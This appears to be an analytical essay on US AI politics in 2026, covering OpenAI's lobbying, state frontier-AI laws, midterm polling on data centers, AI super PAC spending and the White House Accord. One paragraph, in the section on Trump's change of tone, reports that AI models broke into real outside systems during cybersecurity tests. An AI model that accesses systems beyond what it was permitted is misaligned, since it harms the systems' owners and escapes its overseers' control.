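Platformer's columnist agreed with that sentence and listed what OpenAI had done when legislatures tried to regulate it. OpenAI lobbied against SB 1047, a California bill on safety standards that the governor vetoed, and lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act. During the fight over a later California bill, SB 53, a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, a nonprofit advocate who supported the bill. OpenAI was looking into whether Elon Musk, who was suing the company, was directing or influencing its critics. Calvin says OpenAI used the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate those critics.

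Lobbying against a bill doesn't prove that someone was insincere about wanting regulation, because the bill may be a bad one. The subpoena is harder to excuse if the democratic process is supposed to come first. OpenAI's change of course in Illinois could mean that Altman listened to criticism or that he dropped a position once it became embarrassing. If every change of mind counts as proof of Farrow's pattern, no evidence could count against it. A fairer test will be whether OpenAI keeps supporting the audits or lobbies to change them once they start to cost it money in 2028.

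### Can a company want regulation and oppose state laws?

The companies' best defense is that they want one national set of rules. A model is the same in Illinois as in Texas, and 50 different sets of tests and reports would take engineers' time without making anyone safer. Large companies could also afford the lawyers needed to comply more easily than their smaller rivals could. Someone who sincerely wants strict regulation could oppose a state law for these reasons.

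So far, though, the states have avoided much of that confusion. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the Illinois law closely follows California's and New York's in its definitions, thresholds and structure. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market. A developer can prepare largely the same documents for all three, although only Illinois requires the audit.

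The defense also depends on what the company does in Washington. A company can prefer a federal law and still want regulation if it supports a specific, binding federal bill and accepts state laws until that bill passes. If it fights the state laws and offers only general support for a national one, the result in practice is no law. OpenAI's support for the Illinois audits counts in its favor, and the super PAC counts against it.

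OpenAI can also fairly say that eight months is a short time. It called its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", and only Congress can create a national wealth fund or change the tax system. Altman compared the proposals to the New Deal, and Social Security, a New Deal program, didn't pay its first monthly benefits until 1940, more than four years after Roosevelt signed the law. But OpenAI can try a four-day week with its own staff, or give the public a formal role in deciding how ChatGPT should behave, without waiting for Congress.

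### The article's three demands

The New Republic asked first for "genuine transparency" about what AI products can do. Companies have made the most progress on disclosing dangers. OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted a legal duty to publish their safety frameworks and allow audits. Companies have done less to show whether their products are useful, which was the article's main complaint about AI at work. The Illinois law does not require them to show that their chatbots save workers time. OpenAI's April paper proposed measuring AI's effect on work in real time, and the company's records of how people use ChatGPT would be an obvious place to start.

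The second demand was to accept regulation and responsibility "even at financial cost". The Illinois law meets this demand in a small way, since fines and auditors' fees are minor expenses for companies of this size. Lawsuits after a disaster could cost far more, and in the spring OpenAI supported limiting them. The White House Accord that AI companies signed in September is voluntary. Microsoft's promise to pay its full electricity costs may be the most expensive commitment any of these companies has made to the public, if state commissions enforce it.

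The companies have offered least on the third demand, a real say for communities over data centers. Microsoft promises to listen, to station liaisons in the main communities where it builds, and to tell utilities early how much power it will need. It also says zoning laws "rightly" leave such decisions to local officials. But it doesn't promise to go elsewhere if residents vote no, and it plans to lobby for faster permits for power projects, which could leave people less time to object. OpenAI's summary of its 20 ideas includes public input into the design of AI systems and faster construction of the grid, but doesn't mention a town's right to refuse a data center. In Port Washington, where a data center for OpenAI and Oracle was already under construction, residents had to win that right in a referendum.

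## Has hostility to AI changed votes and laws?

When Americans could vote directly on a data center in 2026, they nearly always voted against it, and in many towns those votes changed local law. Other elections are harder to interpret because voters also weigh prices, war, immigration and other issues, so someone who strongly dislikes AI may still choose a candidate for other reasons. Data centers probably helped some Democrats in the midterms, but very few voters considered AI their top issue. In Washington, public worry may have contributed to Donald Trump's softer tone and to a set of voluntary promises by AI companies, though security incidents explain both about as well.

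### Where AI ranks among voters' concerns

In April, Jasmine Sun wrote that AI was rising faster than any other issue in salience, which is how high an issue ranks among the things voters say matter to them. The figures behind this come from Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that tests messages for Democrats. Its March slides, *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), ranked AI 29th of 39 issues, but AI had gained more in importance over the past year than any other. *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), which the firm made the same month for the climate coalition America Is All In, ranked AI 30th of 40.

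Blue Rose used a method called MaxDiff to ask which issues facing the country were most important. In a typical MaxDiff survey, respondents see a few issues at a time and pick the most and least important, then do the same with other combinations, so they can't call everything very important. The pollster turns these choices into one score for each issue. But an issue's rank doesn't show how many votes it could move, and an issue that hardly anyone mentioned two years earlier has a lot of room to rise.

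According to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*, AI ranked 29th among election issues in the firm's polling, above guns, climate change and abortion. Those three issues decide some people's votes, so AI's rank isn't negligible.

ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from a think tank that generally defends the technology industry, dismisses the slides as a Democratic messaging document. It objects to leading questions and to a test advertisement claiming that AI would eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years. These are fair complaints about the firm's findings on policy, but they hardly affect the ranking, because the question behind it doesn't mention either party or any harm from AI.

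### What voters said in the fall

By the fall, pollsters could get almost any answer they liked about AI's importance, depending on how they asked.

| Survey | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News poll, October | Most important issue facing the country | 3% chose AI data centers |
| TrueDot, October 29 | Most important issue in your vote | 3% chose data centers |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove your vote | 1% chose AI |
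| AP Voter Poll, election day | Importance of AI data centers to your vote | about 25% said "crucial" |
| NBC News exit poll, election day | AI and data centers as a factor in your vote for Congress | 23% said crucial, 33% major |

The low figures come from questions that allow only one answer. A voter who cares most about grocery prices and second most about the data center planned near her house won't appear in the 3 percent. The exit poll asked about each issue separately, so she could call both major factors. But someone who had barely thought about data centers until the pollster mentioned them could also call them a major factor.

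*Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) describes a TrueDot survey that tested how much question wording affects the answers. TrueDot split 1,952 registered voters into two halves at random. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only 33 percent said they had. The gap was 24 points, and with about 976 people in each half, chance would rarely produce one larger than 4 or 5 points.

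OpenAI paid for the survey and would presumably prefer data centers to look unimportant, which is a reason to be careful with the 3 percent. NBC's October poll found the same share, however. OpenAI's funding is less of a problem for the experiment, because the same pollster surveyed both halves in the same week. The 57 percent is close to the 56 percent in NBC's exit poll, so a preliminary yes-or-no question might have cut the exit poll's figure to about a third as well.

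Other issues mattered far more to voters. In NBC's exit poll, 90 percent named government corruption as a crucial or major factor and 89 percent named the cost of living. The war in Iran and immigration enforcement were both above 70 percent. Corruption and the cost of living also ranked well ahead of data centers in the AP Voter Poll, a survey of about 80,000 voters in all 50 states (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026).

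Lundry, who tracks local votes and polls on data centers, concludes that this election was about affordability, and that data centers were the part of the problem voters could see. Voters have no ballot on grocery prices, but they can vote down a data center they expect to raise their power bills. When TrueDot asked what worried people about data centers, 23 percent chose electricity bills and 15 percent chose harm from AI.

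Some of the anger was about having no say. In the same survey, 28 percent said that "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote, more than the 23 percent who cited the data centers themselves. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said voters felt the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

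Cygnal, a Republican firm, found AI at the bottom of its list of what drove people's votes. But when it asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, people put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. A politician could reasonably conclude that regulating AI would be popular, but that few people would vote against her for failing to do it.

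### Did data centers help Democrats win?

Democrats won control of Congress on November 3, and several of their most surprising winners had campaigned against data centers. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans all had hard-line positions on data centers. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat Governor Greg Abbott after promising to halt approvals of new data centers. In Ohio's Senate race, Sherrod Brown ran advertisements calling his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers in Ohio". In a memo, the Republicans' Senate campaign committee reportedly called the issue an anchor around Husted's neck.

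Brown won by about five points, so the race would have been a tie if 2.5 percent of Ohio's voters had switched from him to Husted. The 3 percent who put data centers first could therefore have decided it only if nearly all of them would otherwise have voted for Husted, and many were surely Democrats already. In CBS News' exit poll, 87 percent of Democrats opposed a data center in their community, compared with 62 percent of Republicans. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) adds that Republicans mostly voted for Republican candidates anyway.

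Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) makes the case for a "data center election," although the libertarian magazine supports data centers and regrets the result. Its evidence is the exit poll's 56 percent and the ballot measures. The article also acknowledges that Trump and his party were unpopular on almost every subject, and that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't.

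That last comparison isn't conclusive either. Democrats who raised the subject may have been running in more difficult districts, where they would have done worse whatever they talked about. Reason suggests that Republicans had turned against data centers too, so Democrats gained little by attacking them. Mamo noticed that both Abbott and Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, became more skeptical of data centers as election day approached, though he had not seen their private polls. An issue can change policy without deciding any race if candidates of both parties adopt the popular position.

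Blue Rose's own tests also suggest that attacks on data centers were a weak message. In one test, a message about Trump and "Big Tech Billionaires" building data centers raised support by 0.6 points, in the bottom third of messages the firm had tested. A promise that people, not machines, would make important decisions about health care and legal rights raised support by 1.9 points, more than almost any other message. But when the firm compared more than a thousand videos, those with populist messages about AI helped Democrats more than videos on other topics. Attacks on AI may work better when paired with a plan to protect people's jobs and homes, as in the firm's sample video.

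Neither party began the year with an advantage on AI, and in March NBC News found that voters trusted neither on the issue. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a September New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge. After the election, the advocacy group Climate Power published an exit poll by Hart Research in which Democrats led by 21 points on AI data centers among battleground voters (*Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge*, NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026). Climate Power has an interest in that result, but the two polls don't necessarily conflict, because a voter could prefer Democrats on power bills and Republicans on keeping ahead of China.

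### Leading the Future

The largest pro-industry group in the election was Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that launched in August 2025 with about \$100 million in backing. It wants light regulation and a single national set of AI rules that would override state laws. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave \$25 million each, and that Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna, were among the biggest donors. NOTUS (2026) also lists the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity as donors.

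Reported totals for the network's fundraising differ because they cover different organizations. The network said it raised \$125 million in the second half of 2025, including money raised by nonprofit advocacy groups. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s \$51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) gives \$50.8 million, based on federal filings by the super PAC and its affiliates.

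In March, the network spent at least \$500,000 on each of three Republicans in House primaries in Texas and North Carolina, and all three won. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) described the wins as all but guaranteeing three new friendly members of Congress. Laurie Buckhout, the winner in North Carolina, lost to the Democratic incumbent in November.

By late June, Leading the Future had backed candidates in nearly 30 races, but it became much more cautious in the fall. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributes the AI groups' change of tactics to a backlash from both parties. Sledge analyzed federal records and found that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). By October 26, Leading the Future had spent \$7.4 million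 on general election races, while reporting \$34 million in cash across its network. It had also sent more than \$30 million through new Delaware corporations, and a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules.

The industry would probably have spent more on close races if it had believed its money was welcome. But the network may also have wanted to save money for the next Congress or befriend people who were certain to be in it. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

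### The groups on the other side

The main opposing network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Like Leading the Future, it has separate arms to support Democrats and Republicans. Until June, it and its allies were the bigger spenders. Fortune (2026) put spending by "pro-safety" groups at nearly \$28 million and by "pro-innovation" groups at \$22 million. The contest was therefore partly between rival AI companies and their investors. Ordinary voters who disliked both had no super PAC of comparable size.

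Smaller groups also took part. The cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen funds You Can Push Back, which mostly pushes for AI regulation. The Guardrails Alliance describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stricter rules. The table shows some of the races that these groups and the two big networks entered. The figures come from Stan and from White's *Crypto and AI’s \$250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

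| Race | AI-related spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, over \$8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First, about \$15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future, \$4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, \$509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary; Guardrails Alliance, \$612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout won the primary and lost in November |
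| Colorado 8th District | Public First, \$600,000 against Gabe Evans (R); You Can Push Back, \$977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) in his primary | Rutinel won |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, \$960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Marques lost in November |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, \$263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in his primary | Ricketts won |

White gives a lower figure for South Carolina, nearly \$4.1 million. By either figure, the AI industry spent more there than on any other competitive general election race, and the candidate it backed lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her opponent "Data Center Darline".

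### Why wins and losses prove little

A super PAC can have a high success rate even if its advertisements have no effect. If it backs 40 candidates who each have a 97 percent chance of winning without its help and ten who each have a 50 percent chance, it should expect 0.97 × 40 + 0.5 × 10 = 43.8 winners out of 50, or about 88 percent.

Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC network, claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent mostly on safe seats in the general election.

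Losses are just as hard to interpret in a year when one party does badly everywhere. Stan cites Fortune's tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. The candidates' party is a simpler explanation for these defeats than AI. If voters had been choosing candidates by their views on AI, Republicans backed by the pro-regulation network should have done noticeably better than those backed by its rival.

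The New York primary doesn't have that problem, since every candidate was a Democrat. Bores had helped write the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent heavily to stop him, though the group supporting him spent nearly twice as much. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so Democrats could reject Bores without rejecting his cause. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". If so, the industry paid to draw attention to a subject on which most voters disagree with it.

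### The bill to ban superintelligence

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities and systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

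Public opinion supports the bill's general direction but probably not the bill itself. *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, found that on AI, 76 percent put safety first and 12 percent put innovation first. Respondents didn't have to say what they would give up for safety, though. In CBS News' September poll, Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

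Sanders also had his own reasons. He had been attacking AI companies for months, and in June he had proposed taking half the shares of the largest ones. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and warnings from inside the industry gave Sanders another argument. In a Senate speech in early December, he called AI a "national emergency" and again asked for a pause and a ban, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (December 2026).

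The Democrats' victory improves the chances of passing an AI bill, but Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. Not all Democrats want to ban data centers. Mamo told Newsweek's audience that parts of the country want the economic development data centers bring, and that banning their construction in America would be a mistake.

### Trump's change of tone

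On September 14, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, September 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). Two weeks later he signed an agreement on AI safety with AI companies. On October 4 he announced a government AI task force, and in early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, November 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*).

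Trump had a political reason to sound more concerned. In the survey that began the day after his "hoax" remark, 19 percent of likely voters approved of his handling of AI policy and 52 percent disapproved. Among Republicans, 77 percent approved of his performance as president but only 40 percent approved of his handling of AI, and most of the rest were unsure. Seventy-three percent of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation, but only 28 percent thought he did.

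But the timing fits a response to AI hacking just as well. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, which it described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Meta and Google confirmed similar intrusions by their models. Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of the task force, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (October 2026). That choice makes more sense for dealing with hacking and foreign rivals than for calming people about jobs and power bills.

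Competition with China better explains why Trump stopped short of strict regulation. On November 19, just over two weeks after his party lost Congress, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, November 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*). He probably would not have said this if the election had persuaded him that voters wanted strict rules. Public worry may have changed how he talks about AI's dangers, but he still opposed strict regulation.

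### The White House Accord

The commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on September 29, are voluntary. His administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026).

The administration has since set deadlines. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

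Outside audits are more than the federal government had asked for when The New Republic complained about unverifiable promises in April. They should also begin before Illinois's become compulsory in 2028. But Illinois can fine a company that refuses an audit, while a company that breaks a voluntary promise mainly risks its reputation and the president's displeasure. An accord is an easy way for companies worried about hacking incidents to reassure the government. Companies that want one national set of rules can also use it to argue against state rules, which go further.

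Trump could have wanted the accord to satisfy worried voters five weeks before an election, to prevent a security disaster, or to discourage stricter laws. An agreement that requires little of the companies would serve all of those purposes, so its contents don't show which one mattered most. Now that the election is over, the clearest sign of public pressure would be the administration enforcing the deadlines if a company missed them.

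### The market's reaction to the election

The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5 percent on November 5, two days after the election, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (November 2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026) attributes the fall partly to investors' fear that the Democrats' victory would slow the construction of data centers.

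Investors were also worried about how AI companies would finance their spending and whether it would ever pay off. Those worries would have existed whoever won Congress, so the 5.5 percent can't be read as the market's estimate of what angry voters will cost the industry. The Nasdaq was already below its October record before anyone voted.
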